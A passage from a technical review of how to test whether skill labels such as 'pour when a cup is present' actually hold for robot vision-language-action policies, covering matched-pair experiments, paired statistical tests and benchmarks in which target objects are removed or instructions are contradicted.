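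Atrey and colleagues say that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, which carry information from one step to the next. If the cup disappears halfway through a run, such an agent could pour because it remembers the cup. The experimenter can avoid this by removing the cup before the run begins.

### Building matched pairs

In a matched pair, two runs start alike except for the feature under test. Wang and colleagues simulated pairs with the same instruction, scene, objects, starting state, time limit and random seed for the policy. Many VLAs use random noise to generate actions, and when this noise was uncontrolled, the policy produced different actions even from identical starting conditions. Sharing the seed made the action sequences repeatable.

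Pairing runs can reveal changes that the totals don't show. In one camera condition, the success rate didn't change, but 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes, so four must have changed from success to failure and four from failure to success.

Two runs with the same seed and episode number aren't always a true pair. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined a simulator that runs several episodes side by side. When an episode ends, its slot moves on to another starting state, so slots with short episodes get ahead. In a batch that mixed short and long episodes, the second round started from states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of the expected 4, 5, 6 and 7. This could easily happen in a test of a skill label, because if the arm stops early when the cup is missing, the edit changes which starting states later runs receive.

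Islam uses invented data for 40 pairs to show how much incorrect pairing can distort a result. Correct pairing gives a difference of 15 percentage points and a p-value of 0.109, while pairing by episode number gives 40 points and 0.00003. The experiments used scripted controllers instead of trained VLAs, so they don't show how common the problem is. To avoid it, the experimenter only has to record both starting states in each pair and compare them before calculating anything.

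Experimenters can't use a random seed to reproduce the lighting or the exact position of a cup when they test a real robot. They can mark positions on the counter and randomise the order of the runs, so that changes over the day don't correlate with whether the cup is present.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Let c = 1 mean that a cup is under the spout, n = 1 that a blue tray is in place, and B that the policy pours. The dependence on the cup is

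Δ_cup(n) = P(B | do(c=1), n) − P(B | do(c=0), n).

Here do(c=1) means that the experimenter puts the cup there, and n has the same value in both terms. There is therefore one dependence with the tray and another without it. Exchanging c and n gives the effect of the correlate:

Δ_tray(c) = P(B | do(n=1), c) − P(B | do(n=0), c).

Suppose three policies learned from demonstrations in which a blue tray appeared whenever a cup did and never without one. The experimenter runs each policy 100 times in each of four scenes, or cells: cup and tray, cup only, tray only, and neither. All the numbers are invented.

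| Policy | Cup and tray | Cup only | Tray only | Neither | Average dependence on cup | Average effect of tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 93 | 6 | 4 | 89.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 95 | 8 | 91 | 5 | 3.5 | 86.5 |
| C | 95 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 46.5 | 44.5 |

Removing the cup lowers policy A's count from 96 to 6 with the tray and from 93 to 4 without it. These drops of 90 and 89 points give an average dependence of 89.5. The tray changes the count by only 3 points with a cup and 2 without. Policy A is therefore a grounded skill. Policy B responds to the tray and pours onto it 91 times out of 100 when the tray is empty.

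The demonstrations contain only the scenes with both objects or neither. In those scenes, all three policies behave almost identically, pouring 95 or 96 times with both and 4 or 5 times with neither.

The cells show that Policy C needs both objects, although its averages suggest a moderate response to each. The dependence on the cup is 89 points with the tray in place and 4 points without it. "Pour when a cup is under the spout" is therefore incomplete, because the policy rarely pours into a cup on the bare counter.

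The averages can be misleading. Suppose a fourth policy, D, pours 95 times with both objects, 93 with only the cup, 91 with only the tray and 4 with neither. Its averages are 46.5 and 44.5, the same as policy C's. But either object alone is enough for D, so it pours onto an empty tray 91 times, while C does so 6 times. A developer who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether a policy refuses too often, as C does, or regularly spills coffee, as D does.

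Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. One measure of it is the dependence on the cup with the tray minus the dependence on the cup without the tray. This difference is 1 point each for A and B, 85 points for C and −85 points for D.

Kahan and colleagues discuss the same issue for clinical trials that test two treatments at once. An analysis "at the margins" compares everyone who received a treatment with everyone who did not, and so assumes that the treatments don't interact. An analysis "inside the table" compares the separate groups. They advise researchers to state whether they want a treatment's effect with or without the other treatment, and say that results for each group help readers judge the impact of an interaction. For a skill label, this means reporting all four cells. Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample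 than detecting an average effect, but 100 runs per cell are plenty to detect an interaction as large as policy C's.

### Intervals and a test for pairs

The 95 percent Wilson interval is a common way to express the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of runs behind each count in the table. It works reasonably well for rates close to 0 or 100 percent. For policy A, the interval is about 90 to 98 percent with both objects and 3 to 12 percent with only the tray. With ten runs per cell, it would be much wider. For example, nine pours out of ten give an interval of 60 to 98 percent.

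These intervals describe single cells. The comparison between two cells should also use the fact that the runs come in pairs, and *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explicitly does not substitute Wilson intervals for paired tests. It compares policies with McNemar's test, which looks only at the discordant pairs, those in which the two runs had different outcomes. Let u be the number of pairs in which the policy pours only with the cup, and v the number in which it pours only without it. If the cup made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value for unequal u and v is

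p = 2 · Σ C(u+v, x) / 2^(u+v), summed from x = 0 to min(u, v),

where C(u+v, x) is the number of ways to choose x pairs out of u+v.

With the tray in place, policy B poured 95 times with a cup and 91 times without. If it poured in both runs of 88 pairs, only with the cup in 7, only without it in 3, and in neither run of 2, then u = 7 and v = 3, and the p-value is 0.34. The same totals could also come from 4 pairs in which it poured only with the cup and none in which it poured only without it, which would give a p-value of 0.125. The experimenter therefore has to report the pair counts as well as the cell counts.

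Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p test, a small correction to the exact test, because the exact test's false-alarm rate is too far below the nominal rate. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, its actual rate barely exceeded 3 percent even with 100 pairs. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(u+v, u) / 2^(u+v), from the exact p-value, which lowers it from 0.34 to 0.23 in the example. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. Averaged over several settings, the mid-p test needed 43 pairs to detect a 25-point difference with 80 percent probability, while the exact test needed 49.

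The experimenter needs an interval for the difference to show that policy B ignores the cup, because a p-value of 0.23 does not show this. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) uses Newcombe intervals, which take the pairing into account. The interval for B's dependence on the cup runs from about −3 to 11 points. If the experimenter had decided beforehand that only a dependence of at least 20 points would matter, B's dependence would clearly be too small. For policy A with the tray in place, the interval is about 81 to 94 points, assuming that there was no pair of runs in which A poured only when the cup was absent.

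These methods all treat the pairs as independent. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), each random seed contributed three pairs, so the researchers warned that McNemar's test could give p-values that were too small. They relied instead on bootstrap intervals, which they computed by repeatedly resampling the data while keeping each seed's pairs together. Similarly, ten pairs of coffee robot trials with the cup in the same spot give less information than ten pairs with the cup in different spots.

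Independent pairs still describe only one trained network, so a claim about the training method requires testing several.

### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues applied their method to three claims like those in their survey. All three claims came from saliency maps, and the agents were trained by reinforcement learning rather than from demonstrations. In two cases, they measured only how the saliency changed after an edit. Those results show whether the map supports the explanation, but not what the agent does.

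The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. Clearing a column of bricks opens a tunnel that lets the ball reach the top and destroy many bricks quickly. Saliency maps often highlight such tunnels, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at them. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. This left the tunnel intact, so the highlighting should have moved with it. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original highlighting. The researchers concluded that the highlighting depends strongly on location.

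Tosch and colleagues had tested the same idea on an agent's behaviour. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, so that it alone blocked the tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit it. If the agent could build tunnels, these times should have shown some symmetry, for example between the left and right of the board. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and a neighbouring one somewhat more slowly, but took about equally long for most other bricks. It sent the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged. This is stronger evidence against the tunnel explanation than the saliency result, at least for the agent they tested.

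The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, even though it doesn't affect where the player should go. But Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves sees the same scores in the same places. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route.

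Researchers edited a game's score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it at one value, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Over the first 1,000 steps, the agent's reward changed by different amounts depending on the edit, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in the unedited game. Changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 to 0.27 for one type of saliency map. The changes in reward suggest that the agent depended on a number that should have been irrelevant, but the saliency map gave little indication of how much each edit would hurt performance.

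The third claim was that the agent notices nearby Amidar enemies and avoids them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. The correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.06 and 0.04, so distance had almost no effect on saliency. This experiment didn't measure whether the agent avoided nearby enemies, so it may still have done so.

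Tosch and colleagues placed the enemies close to the player and varied how they moved. The agent did surprisingly well at first, but only because it used its jumps, which let the player pass enemies. When the researchers removed the jumps, the player died quickly unless the enemies followed their original loops. They concluded that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid them. Someone who had watched only the original game could reasonably have labelled the skill "avoid enemies".

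### When the edited state is unfamiliar

The main objection to these experiments, as with the empty tray, is that an edited state may be unlike anything in training, so a change in behaviour may show only that the state was unfamiliar.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. On unfamiliar inputs, the scores partly reflect the random seed and the model's tendencies before training, instead of the features it learned to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation, and cites a finding by Hooker and colleagues that this alone can make an explanation look accurate. Training the policy on empty trays would make them familiar, but the experimenter would then be testing a different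 policy.

Editing the state doesn't remove the objection. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that filling in a single path segment in Amidar before the game began cut an agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it brought the agent slightly closer to completing the level. With one to four segments filled in, the agent mostly stood still. An agent trained on the altered game reached 77 percent of the normal reward, so the change didn't make the game much harder. Agents also did worse in states where the network's internal activations were farther from those in training. These failures don't show that the agent had learned the precondition "move only if no segment is filled".

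An edited game might simply be harder, so Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that make the games easier, and had 128 people play an original game and one variation. People coped with the variations far better than the agents did, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' losses. Unfamiliarity could explain them, though, because a Pong opponent that stands still makes the game easier for a person but is still new to the network.

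Confusion is a weaker explanation when the edit triggers a specific behaviour, as with the swapped camera views. The language agent in *Spurious Tool Use* called the tool that had accompanied the answer tags in training, and policy B pours onto the empty tray. Confusion is more plausible for policy A, which stops pouring when the cup disappears.

One reply is to use states that can arise without editing. Witty and colleagues distinguish the states an agent meets when it follows its own policy, the states it could reach by acting differently, and the states no sequence of actions could reach. They produce the second kind by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by letting it take over partway through a game played by a person or another agent. *RACCER* (2023) measures reachability by the number of actions needed, and notes that two states with similar features can be many actions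 apart. For the coffee robot, someone can easily produce the empty-tray state by lifting the cup off before the arm arrives.

Using a reachable state doesn't rule out confusion, because that state may still be absent from the training data. It does ensure that the result matters in practice, since the robot may well encounter an empty tray in a kitchen. However, runs that reach a state naturally often change several things at once. Witty and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to identify the cause of a failure, whereas an edit can change one component at a time. An experimenter should therefore test both naturally reached and edited states where possible.

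Control edits address confusion more directly. Suppose the experimenter replaces the white cup with a red one of the same shape. This changes about as much of the image as removing the cup does, and in the same place, but the named condition is still true. If policy A pours 94 times with the red cup and 6 times with no cup, a general sensitivity to changes under the spout can't explain the difference. If it stops pouring in both cases, the test hasn't separated dependence on the cup from confusion.

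It is hard to make two edits exactly equal in size. Wang and colleagues warn that the same severity level doesn't mean the same physical change for a camera shift and a blur. Counting changed pixels is a reasonable start. The experimenter could also compare how far each edit moves the network's activations, but should not require these distances to match. Removing the cup may change the activations a lot because the policy uses the cup, so matching the distances would remove the effect under test.

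The third reply is to change the condition gradually, for example by moving the cup sideways one centimetre at a time. If the policy responds to the cup's position, pouring should drop off at about the point where the coffee would miss the rim, whichever direction the cup moves. General confusion would not explain why the drop occurs there.

Tosch and colleagues made this kind of graded change by launching the Breakout ball at 72 angles, in steps of 5 degrees. The agent scored nothing with a horizontal launch, because the ball bounced from side to side forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle. It sometimes got stuck with vertical launches too, hitting the ball straight up and down. It handled most other angles, including some it may never have encountered in training, though its performance varied widely. An unfamiliar state therefore doesn't always make an agent fail.

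Wang and colleagues tested each change at three strengths. For a given camera or robot-base shift, they used the same random direction at every strength so that only the size varied. Stronger changes didn't always lower the success rate further. With 20 runs per task at each strength, some of this could be chance, so an experimenter should look for a clear drop near the rim of the cup before interpreting small bumps in the curve.

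## Removing the named condition to see whether the skill stops

The most direct test of a skill label is to make the named condition false and see whether the behaviour still begins. For the coffee robot, this means taking away only the cup. Researchers have run such tests on robot policies and on robot planning models. Some remove the object from the scene, while others leave the scene unchanged and give an instruction naming an object that isn't there.

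### Counting attempts instead of successes

A success rate mixes two probabilities:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Removing the cup makes the second factor zero whatever the policy does, so the experimenter has to count attempts.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) worked in LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated household tasks for robot arms, and sorted every run into one of four categories.

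- Completion: the robot finishes any of the tasks that the scene allows, whether or not anyone asked for it.
- Attempt: the robot finishes nothing, but its gripper touches an object or a fixture such as the stove.
- Non-contact motion: the arm moves 5 cm or more without touching anything.
- Non-start: the robot finishes nothing, touches nothing and moves less than 5 cm.

The categories matter for a policy like SmolVLA, a small VLA, because it can fail to complete a task and still act. When Jang and colleagues gave it an empty instruction, it completed a task in only 2.5 percent of 200 runs, but its gripper touched the stove in 198 of the 200. With the instruction "do something", it touched nothing in 153 runs, but the arm moved at least 5 cm in every one of those runs, and typically about 42 cm.

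*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) distinguishes three similar measures for picking up objects: whether the robot grasped the requested object, whether it grasped anything at all, and whether the gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object. A robot that always picks up the wrong object scores zero on the first measure and 100 percent on the second.

The measure also has to suit the edit. Counting pick-ups works if another object takes the requested one's place. If nothing does, the experimenter has to record something else, such as whether the gripper closed near the object's usual place.

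### The missing bottle

One LIBERO task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the bottle in *LIBERO-PRO*, the arm still went to its usual place and closed the gripper, which they call "grasping the air". When they instead replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the policy grasped the soup.

Both results show that a policy can act without its target, but neither gives a rate. Zhou and colleagues did measure rates, but for moved objects and changed tasks. Policies that succeed in over 90 percent of standard LIBERO runs mostly failed after these changes. With the objects in new positions in the LIBERO-Goal tasks, π₀.₅ had a success rate of 38 percent, and OpenVLA and π₀ had 0. Success is a fair measure here because the robot can still do the task, but it doesn't show how often a policy would grasp at an empty spot.

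*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports measurements from a case closer to the soup case. In LIBERO-PRO's position test, the requested object and another swap places. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training, even though a different object was now there.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) tested what a real robot arm does when the requested object is absent. The researchers put one product on a table, such as ketchup, and told the robot to put that product or a different one in the bin. They ran every combination of four products 20 times. When the requested product was absent, π₀, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅ usually picked up whatever was there, often in more than 75 percent of runs.

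In a larger test with 100 runs per policy, Vo and colleagues counted a run as correct only if the robot picked up nothing. At best, π₀.₅ was correct in about 40 percent of runs, and π₀, π₀-FAST and GR00T N1.5 in about 10 to 15 percent. All four succeeded in at least 80 percent of runs when the only product on the table was the requested one, so they were capable of the task.

The training data make this result unsurprising. Vo and colleagues had recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single product on the table and an instruction naming it, so a policy could match the demonstrators by grasping whatever it saw. If the label "put the ketchup in the bin" means that the robot acts only when there is ketchup, the label is false for such a policy. Because the experiment always left some product on the table, it tested only whether the policy responds to the product's identity. Finding out whether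 the arm would also grasp at a bare table requires removing the product instead of replacing it.

### Failing without refusing

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight VLAs on instructions that no robot could carry out as stated. They rewrote the instructions for 40 LIBERO tasks but kept the scenes, producing 1,413 conflicts of four kinds. The examples here apply these four kinds of conflict to the coffee robot.

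- An instruction-internal conflict contains two demands that exclude each other, such as "pour the coffee and keep the pot level".
- An object-grounding conflict names an object or container that isn't in the scene.
- A spatial-relation conflict names objects that are present but describes their arrangement wrongly, such as "fill the cup to the left of the tray" when the only cup is on the right.
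- A physical-feasibility conflict asks for something the objects don't allow, such as putting the pot inside the cup.

The instructions have one or several steps, and each contains at least one contradiction. Hou and colleagues checked every conflict by hand. They ran each one from five starting states, with and without an added prompt to check the premises, for 14,130 conflict runs per model.

Hou and colleagues paired each conflict run with a premise-consistent run, in which the same model received the original, valid instruction from the same starting state and with the same type of prompt. Because the scene is unchanged, the robot can still complete the original task in the conflict run. If it does, it has clearly carried on despite the conflict. If it doesn't, it may have refused, or it may have pursued the task and fumbled the grasp, which they call Failed Persistence.

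Their rule for refusal therefore has two parts. The policy must complete the valid task, and it must suppress that task's behaviour in the conflict run. Suppose the coffee robot fills the cup in 80 of 100 valid runs. The rule excludes the other 20 pairs of runs, because if the robot can't fill a cup, its failure to pour without one isn't evidence of refusal. If it doesn't pour in 50 of the 80 matching runs without a cup, those 50 are only candidates for refusal, because in 35 of them the arm might have carried the pot to the tray, begun to tilt it and got stuck.

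One successful valid run is weak evidence of ability, because a policy that acts partly at random can succeed once and fail the next time under the same conditions.

To detect suppression, Hou and colleagues compare the two runs on three measures.

The target approach ratio is how much closer the arm came to the object in the conflict run, divided by how much closer it came in the valid run. If the arm came 21 cm closer to the bowl in the conflict run and 28 cm closer in the valid run, the ratio is 0.75. If the arm doesn't move in the conflict run, the ratio is 0.

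Trajectory similarity is exp(−d / 10 cm), where d is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. It is calculated for the whole run and for the first 20 actions.

Action suppression is the proportional reduction in the size of the arm's movements, so a motionless arm scores 1.

The table gives these measures as percentages for runs without the added prompt. The last three columns cover only pairs in which the model completed the valid task but not the conflicting one.

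| Model | Completed with valid instruction | Completed despite conflict | Target approach in failures | Similarity of first 20 actions in failures | Action suppression in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 37.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 19.3 |
| π₀ | 93.1 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 13.3 |
| π₀-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 17.8 |
| π₀.₅ | 94.5 | 77.2 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 19.2 |
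| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 19.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 32.0 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 20.1 |

By completion rate, OpenVLA responds best to false premises, with a drop of 56.2 percentage points, but most of its failed runs don't look like refusals. Across the failed runs, the arm still covered an average of 69 percent of the approach to the original target, and its movements were only 37 percent smaller.

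The similarity of the first 20 actions is harder to interpret because both runs start from the same point and an arm can't get far in 20 actions. If the arm moved 8 cm in a straight line in the valid run, an arm that never moved would still score at least 0.67. Target approach is also ambiguous, since reaching for anything on the same table can bring the arm closer to the target. Low action suppression is the clearest sign that the policies weren't stopping, but it can't show what they were doing instead. Because each measure has limits, Hou and colleagues interpret them together. They also report that the failures varied widely, so Failed Persistence describes a substantial share of them but not all.

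Completion of the original task varied with the kind of conflict. The models completed it in an average of 69.9 percent of runs with instruction-internal conflicts and 64.3 percent with object-grounding conflicts. Completion dropped further with spatial and physical conflicts, to 38.7 and 45.0 points below the valid rate. Action suppression stayed between 10.6 and 12.7 percent for all four kinds, so the larger drops don't show that the robots stopped more often.

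Object-grounding conflicts come closest to removing the object the label names, such as a cup. In these conflicts, completion dropped by 15.2 points for GR00T N1.7 and 49.8 points for OpenVLA, with the other models in between. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar wording, since the valid runs used the original instructions. Testing a reworded instruction with a true premise would control for this.

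The prompt to check the premises didn't help consistently. No model changed in the intended direction on all of target approach, both similarity measures and action suppression. With the prompt, π₀-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 points on conflicting tasks, but also by 38.8 points on valid ones. OpenVLA's fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt disrupted both policies in general and made neither more selective.

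### Planners and impossible requests

A robot can also have a planner that decides what to do before any motor policy runs. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested planners that are vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. Each model saw one still photograph from a robot dataset and an instruction, and described what it would do. No arm moved, so the results are not evidence about motor policies.

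The benchmark has 1,250 images and 6,069 instructions in eight categories, all of which call for the planner to abstain. Abstaining includes refusing and asking for clarification. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the six main models.

| Category | Example | Abstention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | Hand over a rubber duck when there is none | 10.4–75.2 |
| Ambiguous referent | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 0.0–6.0 |
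| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no context | 1.8–23.7 |
| Subjective intent | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 5.0–60.3 |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 2.0–26.0 |
| Missing capability | Say whether an orange smells bad | 7.2–44.8 |
| Contradictory instructions | Hand over a block without touching it | 5.4–36.3 |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 3.6–28.5 |

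Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0 percent of the instructions, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9.2 percent. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for robot planning, abstained on 16.5 percent. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate fell from 14.2 percent without reasoning to 9.8 percent at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that models use the extra reasoning to find workarounds.

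Some failures to abstain are more serious than others. Many users would be happy for a robot to pick one of several blocks. Missing referents and false premises bear more directly on preconditions, because in those cases the plan depends on an object or state that the picture doesn't show. The labels can also be wrong, because a language model described each scene and fixed rules turned the descriptions into instructions. If a description left out an object, a reasonable request involving that object could count as impossible.

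The standard prompt told the models to "Respond with what you would do to complete the task", which encourages action. When Yeke and colleagues added permission to abstain, a list of reasons and some examples, the abstention rate on a subset of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2 to 93.6 percent for Gemini Robotics ER and from 15.4 to 88.6 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Either the planners could recognise most of these cases when prompted to look for them, or they had become reluctant to do anything. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because a planner that refused every request would score 100 percent.

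### Stopping too early

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, test both errors in agents that navigate scanned buildings. An instruction sends the agent to a room to find an object, and the agent has to either identify the object or answer NOT-FOUND. Su and colleagues had a language model replace the object in valid instructions with a plausible one that wasn't in the room. They discarded the replacement if a detector found the new object in any view of the room. Each valid instruction is paired with its altered version, which has the same building, starting point and target room. The test set has 718 such pairs from buildings the agents hadn't seen in training.

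An agent can't establish from the doorway that a plate is missing, so a correct NOT-FOUND may be no more than a lucky guess. The main score penalises guessing. For each run it is

Sʳ · Sᵈ · C · ℓ / max(p, ℓ) · min(1, p / ℓ).

Sʳ is 1 if the agent reached the right room and Sᵈ is 1 if its final answer was right; otherwise each is 0. C is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, p is the length of its search, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Suppose ℓ is 10 metres and the agent answers NOT-FOUND after 2 metres, having seen 30 percent of the objects. Even if the answer is right, the score is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A search that is too long also lowers the score.

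Su and colleagues added a NOT-FOUND option to DUET, a navigation policy trained on example routes. The modified policy reached the right room in 53.8 percent of runs but averaged a score of only 4.2 percent. They report that training on example searches can lead an agent to give up early, because many different searches are reasonable and the examples don't mark when a search is complete. Their own system, ROAM, uses a trained policy to reach the room and a language model to search it. Its best version scored 6.1 percent and both reached the right room and gave the right answer in 37.6 percent of runs.

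ROAM sometimes answered NOT-FOUND although the object was there. In 55.7 percent of these errors, the agent had failed to reach the room, so most of the wrong answers about the object were caused by navigation. Another 31.0 percent came from uncertain recognition and 13.3 percent from problems with the search itself.

A pouring robot could make the same error if the pot hid the cup from the camera. If a tester ran only trials without a cup, a robot that never pours would pass them all, even though its behavior doesn't depend on the cup. The tester also needs trials where the condition is true to distinguish a policy that acts only under that condition from one that rarely acts at all.

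### Four outcomes when the condition fails

When the experimenter takes the cup away, the coffee robot can pour anyway, stop, put a cup back or move incoherently. Only pouring anyway is clear evidence against the label "pours only when a cup is there".

The skill counts as continuing only if the robot still performs the behaviour the label names. Jang and colleagues record an attempt whenever the gripper touches an object or fixture, which would include accidentally bumping into the stove. For the coffee robot, the tester could count a tilt only if it happens above the place where the cup usually stands. Pouring into a bowl that has replaced the cup also counts against the label, although the user may not mind.

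Stopping supports the label if the matched run with a cup and the control with a red cup have ruled out other causes, but it can still do harm. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes policies that left a forbidden task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. If the coffee robot drops the pot without pouring, the result still fits the label, even though the pot may break.

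A robot repairs the condition if it fetches a cup, puts it under the spout and then pours. The label is still true, because there is a cup when the pouring starts. Repair is better evidence for the label than stopping, because the robot responds specifically to what is missing. The tester should check that the robot doesn't also fetch a cup when one is already there, which would suggest a fixed routine. Silver and colleagues' coffee skill begins over an empty spot and then moves to a cup, which could look like repair, but it only reproduces the demonstrations.

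It can be hard to tell whether a planner is repairing the missing condition or carrying on without it. In 287 of the cases where GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, Yeke and colleagues found that it proposed to search for the missing object and then planned as if the search had succeeded. Searching is sensible, and *VLN-NF* requires it, but the planner was wrong to assume the result. A test that uses a single photograph can't show the planner what a search would find.

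Incoherent motion, such as drifting, shaking or knocking things over, may mean that the missing cup disrupted the policy or that the scene was unfamiliar, so it counts neither for nor against the label. Suppose that in 100 runs without a cup, the robot pours 55 times, stops 15 times, fetches a cup 5 times and moves incoherently 25 times. The 55 pours contradict the label, but the other 45 runs do not all support it, because 25 of them are incoherent.

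### "It was never shown how to stop"

A developer can object that the policy could not have passed because its demonstrations never showed the robot holding still. Jang and colleagues confirm that this is typical of VLA training, and note that some developers delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move. Vo and colleagues also partly blame the lack of instructions that name absent objects.

As with the empty tray, this doesn't make the label true of the network, but the cause is still unclear. The policy may not respond to the missing object, or it may respond internally but never have learned to hold still.

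An experiment by Jang and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations and replaced 15 percent of the instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. For those examples, the correct action was to hold still. Three versions trained this way with different random seeds completed no tasks in a total of 1,800 runs when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". A version trained without the replacements completed a task in 60.5 to 63.0 percent of runs. The arm sometimes drifted slowly in the three versions trained to hold still, as small movements added up, but it almost never touched anything.

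Jang and colleagues then tested the three versions that had learned to leave things alone, using instructions that named objects missing from the scene. All three started moving in every run and completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of runs, about as often as the version without the extra training (63.5 percent). The researchers conclude that the training taught these versions what a non-task looks like on the surface, not how to tell whether a task is possible.

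The developer can correctly reply that nobody taught these policies to stop *for a missing object*, but in doing so concedes that the policies did not learn the condition in their labels.

Learning to stop in one situation may not carry over to another either. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, researchers let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a policy trained to suppress it. Some of the suppression-trained policies did not turn on a stove when they had control from the start, but they turned it on in nearly all runs after an early handover and in all runs after a handover midway through the task. A tester should therefore take the cup away at several points, including after the arm has begun to move.

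The objection is weaker when the test doesn't require the robot to stop. If the experimenter moves the cup to another part of the tray, the robot should pour there, and the demonstrations include many examples of pouring. Similarly, the models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* could have grasped the requested object, which was still on the table, but they closed the gripper at its old location. A policy trained with the cup in only one spot may be unable to pour anywhere else, but if it tilts the pot over the old spot, that still shows it doesn't need a cup there to start pouring.

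## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

A VLA receives its skill label as an instruction, so an experimenter can change the label and leave the scene alone. *ConflictVLA-Bench* used impossible instructions to test whether a policy would refrain from acting. An instruction that names a different but feasible task tests whether the label helps to select the behaviour. Suppose a red and a blue cup stand on the tray, and the coffee robot's demonstrators only filled the red one in this scene. If the arm moves to the blue cup when told to fill it, the instruction helps to select the behaviour. If the arm fills the red cup again, the instruction may only have accompanied the behaviour in training.

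*Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving VLAs, builds matched pairs of this kind. Both runs start with the same map, vehicle states, history and random seed, but the passenger asks to turn left in one and to go straight in the other. Each instruction has its own success criterion, so a car that drives the same way regardless of the instruction can't meet both. It could still pass half of the runs, so a tester should count the pairs in which both runs succeed.

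### Removing the instruction

A simpler test is to give no instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three VLAs on the standard LIBERO tasks with and without language. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Average with instruction | Average without | Spatial, without | Object, without | Goal, without | Long, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
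| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

The ten tasks in the Goal column share one scene, so the image doesn't indicate which task the robot should do. A policy that performed the same task every time would score 10 percent, about what OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅ scored. In the other groups, the scene usually identifies the task, so a policy can do well without reading the instruction. Zhou and colleagues had likewise found that nonsense instructions changed the policies' behaviour very little.

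π₀'s low score might suggest that it relies on the instruction. But an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input that could disrupt the policy, so the tester needs a valid instruction for a different task.

### Naming another task

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns them new, feasible instructions. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks whose targets were only background objects in the original tasks.
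- CF-Object has 10 tasks that name a different object from the original one.
- CF-Long has 10 tasks with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that the policies never saw during fine-tuning.

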